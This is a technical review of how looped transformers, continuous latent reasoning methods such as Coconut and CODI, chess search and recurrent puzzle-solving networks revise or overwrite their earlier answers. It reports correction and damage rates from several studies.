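At loop 8, 44% of Huginn's MMLU answers and 60% of its ARC answers had not reached their final form. Olszowiec and colleagues found that about 90% of ordinary tokens were fixed by loops 8 to 11, so the tokens that decide an answer seem to change later. Their study stopped at loop 16, but 16% of the MMLU answers and 23% of the ARC answers changed after that point.

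Many of these changes did not improve the answer. On MMLU, Huginn corrected 25% of its wrong first-loop answers and changed 34% of its right ones to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose by 11.7 points only because so few of its first-loop answers were right. On ARC, it corrected 22% of its wrong answers and changed 82% of its right ones to wrong ones, close to the 25% and 75% expected from random guessing among four options. Its final accuracy on ARC was 21%, so it probably could not match the letters to the options in this format. When Luo and Yu scored the full text of each option on a smaller set of ARC questions, Huginn's accuracy was 49%.

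They also tested whether the changes in Huginn's scores tended to favour the leading answer. They kept the size of each change but shuffled which option received it, trying all 24 arrangements. On MMLU, the leading answer stayed ahead in 82% of the shuffled cases and 78% of the real ones. On ARC, it stayed ahead in 77% of the shuffled cases and 70% of the real ones. Huginn's later loops therefore tended slightly to reduce the leading answer's advantage. Ouro showed no clear difference between the shuffled and real cases.

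### What later loops leave for later tokens

Even when a later loop does not change the current token, it can affect the tokens that follow. A transformer stores some of the results for each token in the KV cache, which attention reads when the model processes later tokens. Ouro keeps a separate cache for each of its four loops. To save memory, Zhu and colleagues tried keeping only one cache while the model wrote its answer.

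| Memory kept while writing | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| All four loops | 78.92% | 82.40% |
| First loop only | 18.73% | 8.43% |
| Last loop only | 78.85% | 80.40% |
| Average of the four | 78.73% | 78.52% |

With only the first loop's memory, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 60 points, but with only the last loop's memory it barely fell. Both versions make some loops read a memory they were not trained to use, so this mismatch could explain some of the 60-point loss but probably not most of it. The later loops must therefore store information that the following tokens need, even when the first loop had already determined the current token.

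This may also explain why Ouro-2.6B-Thinking had settled 90% of its answer tokens on MATH by the first loop but solved only 3.0% of AIME 2024 problems when limited to one loop. Olszowiec and colleagues measured each token after text that the model had written with all its loops. A model limited to one loop has neither that text nor the memory that goes with it. Small differences also add up over many tokens. If each token independently had a 90% chance of matching, all of 50 tokens would match only about 0.5% of the time.

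Attention patterns give more direct evidence that later loops gather information. Olszowiec and colleagues gave the models a short passage that stated the answer to a question, then asked the question. At the first loop, no model paid more attention to the answer than an even spread over the text would give it. Within two more loops, Ouro-1.4B's attention to the answer rose 16-fold, to about twice the even level. Huginn reached a similar level more gradually, while Parcae and Rec-OLMo stayed near the even level throughout.

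*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded Huginn's states during arithmetic problems and found little evidence that looping is a hidden version of writing out steps. A later section discusses those states further.

### Right predictions overwritten

To measure damage as well as correction, Olszowiec and colleagues had the models predict each next token of the prompts, where the real next token is known. They report the shares of all tokens that were fixed and broken between the first and last loops. The table converts these shares into approximate correction and damage rates, using averages over five sets of prompts.

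| Model | Accuracy, first loop | Accuracy, last loop | Fixed | Broken | Correction rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 53.4% | 58.0% | 7.0% | 2.4% | 15% | 4% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 48.4% | 46.3% | 7.0% | 9.1% | 14% | 19% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 56.1% | 60.2% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 16% | 6% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 47.6% | 45.2% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 7% | 13% |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 24.0% | 42.0% | 20.1% | 2.1% | 26% | 9% |
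| Parcae-1.3B | 36.8% | 40.2% | 6.5% | 3.1% | 10% | 8% |
| Huginn | 45.4% | 62.0% | 19.1% | 2.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Rec-OLMo | 43.7% | 45.3% | 4.3% | 2.8% | 8% | 6% |

Huginn had the highest correction rate and one of the lower damage rates. In the two Thinking models, later loops changed more predictions from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and these models did best at the first or second loop on most prompt sets. They also became less calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

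These figures measure how well the models predict the next word of a question, not how often they solve it. The Thinking models needed three or four loops to do well on AIME. Fine-tuning on written solutions may have made their later loops worse at predicting other people's questions. Olszowiec and colleagues also ran Ouro for six loops, two more than in most of its training, which lowered the last-loop figures. Ouro-1.4B reached 60.5% at its best loop and 58.0% at the sixth.

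For 3% to 11% of prompt tokens, an earlier loop predicted the right token but the last loop did not. A majority vote across the loops never did better than the best single loop.

In *Think-at-Hard*, Fu, You and colleagues (2025) call this kind of damage latent overthinking. They fine-tuned an ordinary Qwen3-1.7B model to loop twice in Ouro's design, so their results do not describe the released Ouro models. On held-out reasoning text, the first loop predicted 73.1% of tokens correctly. The second loop corrected 8.7% of all tokens and turned 2.1% from right to wrong, which gives a correction rate of 32% and a damage rate of 3%. Accuracy rose to 79.7%, so looping every token helped on balance.

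If the second loop ran only where the first was wrong, it could not make any correct predictions wrong, and accuracy would reach 81.8%. When the model writes its own answers, nobody knows in advance which tokens are wrong, so Fu and colleagues used the predictions of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, as a stand-in for the right tokens. Accuracy on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition rose from 40.6% with two loops on every token to 47.9% with selective looping. This probably overstates the benefit of selection alone, because choosing tokens by comparison with a stronger model passes on some of that model's knowledge.

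They then built Think-at-Hard (TaH), a model that itself chooses which tokens get a second loop. After the first loop, a small network estimates whether each token's prediction is likely to be wrong. Only tokens with a likely error, about 7% of the total, go through the second loop, where small additional weights adapt the shared block. The model most often looped again before words such as "But" and "So", where the reasoning can change direction. All versions in the table were trained on the same data, and the scores are averages over nine benchmarks.

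| Model size | No loop | Ouro's design, two loops | TaH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 29.9% | 29.1% | 32.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 47.5% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| 4 billion | 64.6% | 65.4% | 66.3% |

More of TaH's gain came from better first predictions than from the second loop. When Fu and colleagues limited the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model to one loop, it still scored 49.6%, 2.1 points above the ordinary model. The second loop added 1.7 points, for a total lead of 3.8. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on longer written traces.

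### Knowing when to stop

An exit gate is meant to give each token as many loops as it needs. Ouro's gate was useful in Zhu and colleagues' own tests. At an average of 2.5 loops, Ouro scored about 66% on MMLU with the fully trained gate and about 64% with the gate after only its first stage of training. A simple rule that ended the looping once the hidden state had nearly stopped changing scored within one or two points of the fully trained gate.

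Olszowiec and colleagues found that the gates fired late, 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the token was fixed in Ouro and 16.6 loops after in LoopUS. But they counted a gate as firing only once its stopping probability stayed above 50%, which is stricter than Ouro's rule. A gate that gave 30% at every loop would never fire under their definition, whereas Ouro's rule uses a running total, which would pass 50% at the second loop. Zhu and colleagues also trained Ouro's gate to continue while the loss was falling. The loss can keep falling after the token is fixed, since the model may still be growing more confident in it.

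Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, compared Ouro's gate with simple stopping rules on two model sizes and six benchmarks. Some rules stopped when the model was confident enough, others when its predictions or hidden states had stopped changing much. For each of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, they chose the best rule on separate data. The chosen rule was more accurate than the gate in five cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Most differences in accuracy were under one point and came from single runs, so the gate was competitive but no better overall than rules that need no training.

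Popescu and colleagues traced the weakness of learned gates to the way training uses them. Because the gate's probabilities weight each loop's loss, the gate affects what the loops learn as well as when they stop. To separate these effects, they used small six-loop models that solved arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations. They trained one group with fixed loss weights that favoured the early loops, then added a confidence rule to decide when to stop. These models reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.4 loops and 99% with 1.6. Models trained jointly with a simple gate needed an average of 2.8 loops to reach 95% and never reached 98%.

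The researchers then froze both kinds of model and trained new gates on them. The new gates worked well on the models originally trained with fixed weights but gave no improvement on those originally trained with a gate. Joint training had therefore made the second group's intermediate predictions worse, and a better stopping rule could not fix them.

The fixed-weight models stayed uncertain for more loops on expressions with more operations, which seems to conflict with the eight-model study's finding that difficulty barely matters. A likely explanation is that the small models had to finish the whole calculation inside the loops before giving one answer, so each extra operation added to the loops' work. On MATH, the models could write out intermediate steps, so a harder problem could lead to more text without making each token harder. Huginn's extra changes on three-digit arithmetic fit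 this explanation. Also, Popescu and colleagues measured uncertainty, which can last for several loops without the leading answer changing.

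## Does continuous thought keep several answers open?

Unlike looping, continuous thought runs all the model's layers again at a new position, with the last hidden state as the input. Supporters argue that one hidden state can carry several candidate answers, so the model can put off choosing between them. This delay could prevent a wrong first choice, but it would not correct one already made.

### From the prompt to hidden steps and back

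The best-known version is Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. After the question, a special marker switches the model into a hidden mode. The model processes the prompt and produces a final hidden state, h(t), at the last position t. Coconut skips the output head and feeds this state back:

input(t+1) = h(t)

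The model repeats this K times, usually six, and then a second marker returns it to ordinary text for the answer. Each hidden step can attend to the prompt and all earlier hidden steps, so a later step does not erase what an earlier one held, whereas in a carry loop it can.

No dataset records what the hidden states should contain, so Coconut learns them in stages. The model first learns to write out full solutions. In the next stage, hidden steps replace the first written step, and the model learns to write the rest. Each later stage replaces one more written step, until only the answer remains. The loss covers only the remaining text, so training rewards hidden states that help predict that text, whether or not they encode the steps they replaced. Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8K with these stages and 14.4% without them, while a model that answered directly scored 16.5%.

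*CODI* (2025) uses hidden steps from the start. One model learns two tasks, writing out the reasoning (the teacher task) and answering after hidden steps (the student task). Training also pulls the student's hidden state at one key token, near the answer, towards the teacher's:

loss = α × teacher loss + β × student loss + γ × mismatch between the two states

*SIM-CoT* (2025) supervises every hidden step. An extra decoder, used only during training, has to reproduce each written step from the matching hidden state. *SIM-CoT* reports that Coconut collapses with 8 or 16 hidden steps, while the supervised version stays stable.

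### Several branches in one vector

A written token commits the model to one branch of a problem. According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), this commitment makes precise computation possible but risks an early mistake. A vector can instead be the sum of the vectors for several tokens, which researchers call superposition.

In a small graph with the arrows R→A, R→B, A→C, B→D, D→X and E→Y, the question is whether X or Y can be reached from R. A model that writes one node at a time has to choose between A and B. If it picks A, it reaches a dead end at C and has to go back. A model with continuous thought could hold R, A and B after one hidden step, add C and D after two, and add X after three. If these six nodes have equal weight, and all node vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the final state has an overlap of 1/√6, or about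 0.41, with X and zero with Y, so the model answers X.

Nothing in this example replaces a wrong candidate. A and C stay in the vector to the end, and the model never preferred them.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao et al., 2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can solve such problems in D hidden steps, where D is the graph's diameter, the greatest number of arrows separating any two connected nodes. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer with written steps needs on the order of n² steps for n nodes, though there may be one that needs fewer steps.

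The proof also makes strong assumptions: every node is a single token, exactly one of the two targets can be reached, and all token vectors are at right angles to each other. The construction divides each state into several blocks, three of which each need at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each state would need more than 150,000 numbers, while a state in the small version has 768. Vectors that are nearly at right angles may be good enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

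Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies training in a simplified two-layer transformer. Under mild assumptions, a quantity that measures the strength of the model's local search stays bounded, which keeps the model from concentrating entirely on one branch.

### Coconut's search

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of puzzles that use invented categories ("Every zumpus is a timpus") and ask which of two categories someone belongs to. The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 scored 97.0% with Coconut and 77.5% with written reasoning.

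To see what the hidden steps held, they switched the model back to text after one or two of them and recorded the probability of each category it might write next. In their main example, Alex belonged to four categories. After one hidden step, the most likely category was "lempus", one of the four, with a probability of 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", with a probability of 0.87, reached through "grimpus", another of the four. The model gave the wrong answer when it returned to text after one hidden step and the right answer when it returned after two.

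This looks like reconsideration, although a lead of 0.33 is a weak first preference. Across the test set, probability was spread over several categories after the first step and more concentrated after the second. Hao and colleagues do not report how often the lead moved from a wrong branch to a right one.

One of the paper's own controls already cast doubt on the search explanation. It kept the staged training but replaced the hidden states with a learned "pause" token, which carries nothing forward from one step to the next. This model scored 96.6%. A model trained in the same stages with no extra steps scored 95.5%, so nearly all the gain came from the training schedule.

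Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, later found the search-like pattern in the pause-token model too. They also trained a Coconut model with some examples mixed in from other training stages. This model still fed its hidden states back, but the pattern was reversed, with probability on the candidates falling at greater depth. The pattern is therefore poor evidence that the fed-back states carry out a search.

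### Deleting, corrupting and swapping the steps

A more direct test is to remove the hidden steps and check whether the answers change. The table gives Aswal and colleagues' results for GPT-2. The last column is the net share of errors fixed, calculated with the earlier formula by treating the answer without hidden steps as the first answer.

| Model | ProsQA, without → with | GSM8K, without → with | Net share fixed, GSM8K |
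|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 97.8% → 98.0% | 7.7% → 35.7% | 30% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 25.6% → 41.8% | 22% |
| Pause tokens | 95.6% → 95.4% | 21.4% → 26.4% | 6% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 91.8% → 96.0% | 39.1% → 30.8% | −14% |

CODI is the most informative case on ProsQA because it got about 100 of the 500 questions wrong without hidden steps, and adding them did not reduce that number. On GSM8K the steps clearly mattered. The mixed-stage model did better without them, probably because its training still included written solutions and it went back to writing them.

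Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found the same on ProsQA in four fine-tuned Coconut models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the hidden steps lowered scores by at most one point. In GPT-2, the final answer was the leading candidate from the start of the hidden steps to the end.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether training explained the advantage. They trained models so that the same model could answer directly, after written reasoning, or after hidden steps. On two logic datasets, including ProsQA, using hidden steps instead of answering directly made no difference for Coconut and a difference of at most 0.4 points for CODI.

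In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead corrupted the steps by adding noise over a hundred times the size of the hidden state just before the answer. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 37.0% to 20.6% when trained with Coconut, and from 56.0% to 10.1% when trained with SIM-CoT. With the same noise on a written token, a model trained on written reasoning fell from 61.7% to almost zero. But that model also fell to 0.4% on ProsQA, where guessing would give 50%, so the noise must have ruined its output altogether. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much more it relied on its reasoning than the other two models did.

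Swapping steps between questions is gentler, because the model still receives the kind of input it normally produces. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU. Swapping written reasoning changed 53% to 75% of answers, while swapping hidden steps changed 8% to 23%. Coconut's accuracy barely moved (from 60.9% to 61.0% in Llama 3 8B). However, the models had learned their hidden steps on logic puzzles, so those steps may never have helped much on general-knowledge questions.

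Hidden states can influence a model's answer even if the model gives the same answer without them. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in Coconut's hidden states to which the answer was most sensitive and amplified them up to a hundredfold. On ProsQA, this changed the model's answers significantly more often than amplifying random directions did, even though deleting the steps had almost no effect.

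### Following a changed graph

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, changed the problem rather than the hidden steps. They altered a link in each of 405 ProsQA puzzles so that the other candidate became the right answer, then counted how often a model that had solved the original puzzle switched its answer. GPT-2 with written reasoning switched 72.5% of the time, compared with 16.6% for Coconut and 3.8% for CODI.

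Unfamiliar graphs do not seem to be the reason, because near the end of training, accuracy was 96.8% on edits that left the answer unchanged but 20.9% on edits that reversed it. Guessing would have given about 50% on the edits that reversed the answer, so the model was usually giving the old answer. A model that searched the graph should have changed its answer.

Coconut lost this ability during training. As hidden steps replaced the second and third written steps, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the rate of switching fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. When Jin and colleagues delayed the third stage by six passes through the data, the drop also came six passes later. In separate runs, training each hidden state to predict the first token of the category reached by the step it replaced raised the final switching rate from 10% to 30%. This supports *SIM-CoT*'s case for supervising the steps,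 but written reasoning still did much better.

### One candidate or several?

Some models seem to hold more than one candidate answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary. Partway through the hidden steps, the right next node had the highest probability, but its wrong neighbours still had a substantial share. Removing the hidden steps cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

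That drop overstates what the model lost. A score of 13.8% on a choice between two targets means it often named neither. Training had taught it to name the first node on the path after one hidden step, the second after two, and so on. With no hidden steps, it may have answered a different question.

Width mattered more than depth in these models. With hidden states of 64 numbers or fewer, accuracy never passed 68.3%, even with 12 layers. This fits the theoretical construction in *Reasoning by Superposition*, which would need hidden states of at least 120 numbers for 40 tokens.

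Models that first learned to predict ordinary text behave differently. In Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training, the next input is an average of token vectors weighted by their probabilities. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* that models given such mixtures mostly follow the most likely token and suppress the rest. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the mixtures in QwQ-32B were close to single tokens, with an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about that of a 96-to-4 split between two tokens. The model processed them almost exactly as it processed the top token alone.

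To look for alternative answers, Cui and colleagues ran GPT-2 for some hidden steps on GSM8K problems, then sampled 100 text completions. As a control, they instead fixed the same number of written steps and sampled the rest.

| Steps before sampling | Distinct answers, hidden | Distinct answers, written | Right at least once, hidden | Right at least once, written | Majority vote, hidden | Majority vote, written |
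|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 | 9.3 | 82.3% | 62.2% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 75.7% | 48.3% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 69.1% | 44.1% | 39.4% | 43.6% |

Hidden steps left far more answers possible, but the number shrank as the steps went on, whereas a full breadth-first search would keep adding branches. The extra answers did not make the majority vote more accurate. They may not be candidates the model was comparing, because a model that is merely uncertain will also produce many different numbers in 100 tries, some of them right by luck.

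On long arithmetic chains, CODI seems to keep track of very few intermediate results. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that usually only the last one or two could be decoded from CODI's hidden steps.

### Replacing a wrong candidate

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) come closest to following a choice as the model makes it. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, they chose questions that a model answered "yes" on some runs and "no" on others, and measured the support for each answer at every hidden step. When scored on a fixed answer template, the models strongly favored one answer early on. A separate reading of the hidden states showed more support for the other answer until that support dropped at the last step.

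This suggests that a model can commit to an answer late, but the measure cannot detect a reversal. It records the smaller of the two probabilities, so a model that moved from 70% "yes" to 70% "no" would score 0.3 both before and after. The other test, on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, stopped the model after each hidden step and counted a question as solved from the first right answer onwards, so the count cannot fall even if the model later abandons that answer.

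Dilgren and Wiegreffe's stopping test does detect such changes. They recorded the first step at which the model gave its final answer and the step after which the answer no longer changed. On the logic datasets, both usually came before any hidden step, so the models almost never replaced an answer, right or wrong. On GSM8K, the models needed some of their hidden steps, but the test does not show how often they corrected a wrong answer, because it compares each answer with the model's own final one, which may be wrong.

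Coconut's hidden states may damage some of its answers. Jin and colleagues turned GSM8K into a choice between two answers and set all of these states to zero, which corrected 18.0% of Coconut's wrong answers. But with only two options, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, so random disruption could have had the same effect.

The net shares of 22% and 30% on GSM8K are therefore the best estimates of how often hidden steps turn a wrong answer into a right one, and they are probably too high. Coconut and CODI learned to answer after six hidden steps, so an answer forced before the first step mostly reflects an unfinished calculation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could also read the expected intermediate results from many of the hidden states when the final answer was right, which suggests that the model was still calculating and had no earlier answer to overturn. The evidence that a model favours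 a wrong candidate and then drops it is still limited to individual cases such as "lempus", with no measured rate.

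## Do networks trained on puzzles and games revise their first plan?

In puzzles and games, researchers can often see a network's first plan and score it. A chess puzzle has a winning move, a level of a box-pushing game ends up solved or stuck, and every cell of a Sudoku grid is right or wrong. Revisions that improve or worsen the plan are therefore easier to count than in a language model's hidden states.

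### How tree search overturns a first choice

The clearest kind of reconsideration in games happens outside the network, in a search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, and the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero follows the same design. The network gives each legal move a probability (the policy) and estimates the outcome of the game from a position (the value). The search then runs many simulations. Each one follows a line of moves to an unevaluated position, gets a value for it from the network, and uses that value to update every move on the line. The engine plays the move it tried most often, which may not be the one to which the policy gave the highest probability.

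A common rule for choosing which move to try next gives each one a score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value over its simulations so far, P is the probability the policy gives it, n is how many times the search has tried it, N is the total number of simulations, and c sets the weight of the second term. The search tries high-probability moves early. The second term shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the average value counts for more.

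Suppose the policy gives a quiet move 80% and a sacrifice 20%, c is 1, and an untried move has a Q of 0. Every simulation of the quiet move returns a value of 0.5. The first 13 simulations all go to the quiet move, which lowers its score to 0.706 and raises the sacrifice's to 0.721. The 14th simulation tries the sacrifice and returns only 0.4, because the position looks bad just after giving up the piece. The sacrifice still leads by 0.774 to 0.714, since the search has tried it only once. The next simulation looks further ahead and finds a winning attack worth 0.9. If later simulations of the sacrifice also return 0.9, it stays in the lead, and after 40 simulations it has 27 visits to the quiet move's 13. The engine then plays the sacrifice, whereas with a limit of 20 simulations it would have played the quiet move.

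In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) measured how often search changes Leela's move on two sets of tactical puzzles. In the first set, the network ranked a wrong move first, although an earlier layer had ranked the right one first. In the second, the network ranked the right move first. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine played the right first move, by the number of positions it could evaluate. With only one position, it plays the policy's top-ranked move.

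| Policy's favourite | Puzzles | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 8,648 | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Right | 23,601 | 100% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100% |

The first row is a correction rate, and subtracting the second row from 100% gives a damage rate. No method described so far comes close to this combination, but these puzzles were unusually easy to correct. The researchers chose puzzles in which the network could find the rest of the winning line once given the first move. In 97.0% of the first set, the network's value estimate was higher after the right move than after the move it preferred, so the search usually only had to try the right move to reach the higher estimate.

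Sandmann and colleagues point out that the solutions a reasoning model samples during reinforcement learning have no equivalent of the values that tree search passes back. If the model rarely writes the right line of reasoning, training can rarely reward it.

### Right moves that a chess network drops

The top-ranked move in Leela's network can also change within a single forward pass. The network has 15 layers and no loops. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to decode a move after each layer. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move went from queen moves to captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and only the final output gave the winning knight sacrifice. Through the middle layers, the ranking of moves was almost uncorrelated with the final ranking. Move choices still improved with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the 11th reached an Elo rating (the standard measure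 of chess strength) of 1,082, and the full network reached 2,268.

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) shows a similar shift in a network that applies the same layers repeatedly. In the paper's chess example, the network gave some weight to a queen check and several rook moves at the 15th iteration, and later settled on a rook move. This is a single example, and the queen check may never have been the network's top choice.

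Some of Leela's changes replace a correct move with a wrong one. The full network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The published rates imply that an earlier layer had the right move in about 450 of the puzzles it failed, or roughly two in five. Some of those right moves could have been lucky, since any of 15 layers could produce one. Repeatedly forcing answers during written reasoning has the same problem.

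Several findings suggest luck is not the main explanation. In the larger set of 8,648 lost puzzles, 63.4% were still solved after the last layer's attention step, so only the final feed-forward step overturned them. The network also represented later moves of the winning line, and those moves affected the probability of the right first move. For example, one attention link carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting this link had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 links in the same attention head.

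The network replaced the right move with a quiet one in 68.3% of these puzzles, although 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected a learned preference for safe play. They shifted the hidden states near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. On the general set, the network then solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed (about 45% of them) and failed 129 it had previously solved (1.5%). On the separate set of lost puzzles, the change recovered 71.7%.

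With the shift, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift did more than restore dropped answers. Sacrifices are the right move far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so a less cautious network might play worse overall. A policy read from the second-to-last layer chose the right move in 43.7% of the lost puzzles and 76.7% of the solved ones. Across the two sets, the last layer therefore replaced about 3,800 right moves with wrong ones and corrected about 5,500 wrong moves, so it is useful on balance even on these puzzles.

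### Extra time before the first move

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid and onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving it a search procedure or a simulator of the game. Their best version has three layers that run three times per move, and its hidden state carries over between moves. It solved 99% of the ordinary test levels.

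Researchers can give this agent more computation by making it stand still at the start of a level while its network keeps running. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and found that six such "thinking steps" raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 points. Without the extra steps, the agent solved 76.6% of levels. With them, it solved another 6.87% but failed 2.23% that it had previously solved. The correction rate was therefore 29%, well above the 10% needed to offset the damage rate of 3%. Beyond 16 steps, the success rate fell slightly.

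The extra time mostly prevented hasty pushes. On levels that the agent solved only when given the six steps before moving, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early without them. In one such level, it blocked a second box's path while moving the first, but with the extra steps it pushed the boxes in an order that worked.

These rates compare two complete attempts at a level, so the "first answer" is what the agent does without extra time. The agent may have acted on an unfinished plan, as a language model does when researchers force it to answer early.

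The agent also learned by itself to gain time for planning. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carried a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to predict its future box pushes and scored the predictions with F1, which penalises both missed and false predictions. On hard levels, the score was 51% when the agent began to circle and 68% at similar points when it did not. The score then rose faster during the circling. Forcing six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, which suggests that most of them also gave the agent time to plan.

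### Plans that form and disappear

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to show the plans of a similar agent. For each square, the probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box off it, if at all. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions form routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first followed a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. In another, the route for a box first led to one target, then changed to lead to a different one.

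In Sokoban, these examples come closest to showing an agent drop a wrong first plan, but the researchers chose them by hand and did not count how often this happens. They also measured the agent's plans on 1,000 levels during five thinking steps, and the probe's predictions became steadily more accurate. However, the probe predicts what the agent will eventually do, so higher accuracy means that the plan is getting closer to the agent's later behaviour, which could still be wrong.

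The plans influence the agent's behaviour. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and changed the agent's hidden state to favour the long one. Depending on which layer they changed, the agent took the long route itself in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size led to the long route in at most 34% of levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues came close to testing reconsideration directly when they forced a poor plan into the agent's hidden state and then stopped interfering. In most cases, the agent formed a better plan and followed it, though they report no rate. They also changed only part of the hidden state, so what remained of the original plan may have helped the agent recover.

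The agent could also change plans for no benefit. In a level with two equally good routes, it took three steps along one, returned to the start and took the other.

Researchers disagree about whether this process is a search. Bush and colleagues think it resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, evaluating plans as it goes. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network holds several complete plans at once or stores a value for each, though they have low confidence in this result. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), that parts of the network extend routes square by square from both ends and put negative values at obstacles. A blocked route could therefore fade without the network comparing finished plans.

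### Networks that redraft a whole grid

Another group of small networks produces a complete answer and refines it repeatedly. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), released in 2025 with 27 million parameters, has a fast module and a slow one. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow module's state stays fixed. The slow module then updates once, using the result, and the cycle starts again:

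fast state ← f(fast state, slow state, puzzle), repeated several times

slow state ← g(slow state, fast state)

The model decodes its answer from the slow state. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network of about 7 million parameters to update two states, one for the current answer and one for working notes. According to *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles*, a network that passes on only its latest answer has no record of what it has changed, so it may undo an improvement. TRM can keep that record in its working notes.

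Training compares the decoded grid with the solution after each of up to 16 refinement rounds. The network therefore learns to improve its own drafts, and the training signal covers every cell.

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, measured how long such models take to settle on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles with unique solutions. They looked for a resting point of the hidden state that decodes to the correct grid, then counted the layer passes until the state came close to that point and stayed there. The median was 1,032 passes for HRM and 234 for the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which is designed to stop when its state stops changing.

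The answer can be final well before the state comes to rest. In both models, the state tends to oscillate around its resting point, spiralling in HRM and flipping from side to side in FPRM. When Park and Rusch removed FPRM's slowest oscillation near the end, the model settled after 162 passes instead of 218 and gave the same answer. But suppressing the oscillation earlier made the model less accurate, so oscillation can help while the answer is still changing.

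A settled state can also hold a wrong answer. FPRM stopped on every Sudoku puzzle, and 8.9% of its final grids were wrong. Park and Rusch built a model called QRR that ignores certain rotations of the hidden state, because these cannot affect its answer. It stopped on 98.0% of puzzles, and 0.1% of those grids were wrong. Nearly all of its errors were on puzzles where it never settled, so a user would know to distrust those answers.

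### Finished puzzles undone

TRM can lose a solution it has found. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) ran TRM and their own model, InfiLoop, for 72 updates on Sudoku-Extreme and decoded the grid after each update. They call this loss latent overthinking, which is also Fu and colleagues' term for overwritten predictions in looped language models.

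| Measure | TRM | InfiLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Right cells at update 36 that later turned wrong at least once | 20.9% | 2.4% |
| Cell changes per puzzle, updates 36 to 72 | 77.0 | 24.0 |
| Net change in wrong cells per puzzle, updates 36 to 72 | +0.21 | −1.25 |
| Solved puzzles no longer solved 36 updates later | 19.7% | 0% |

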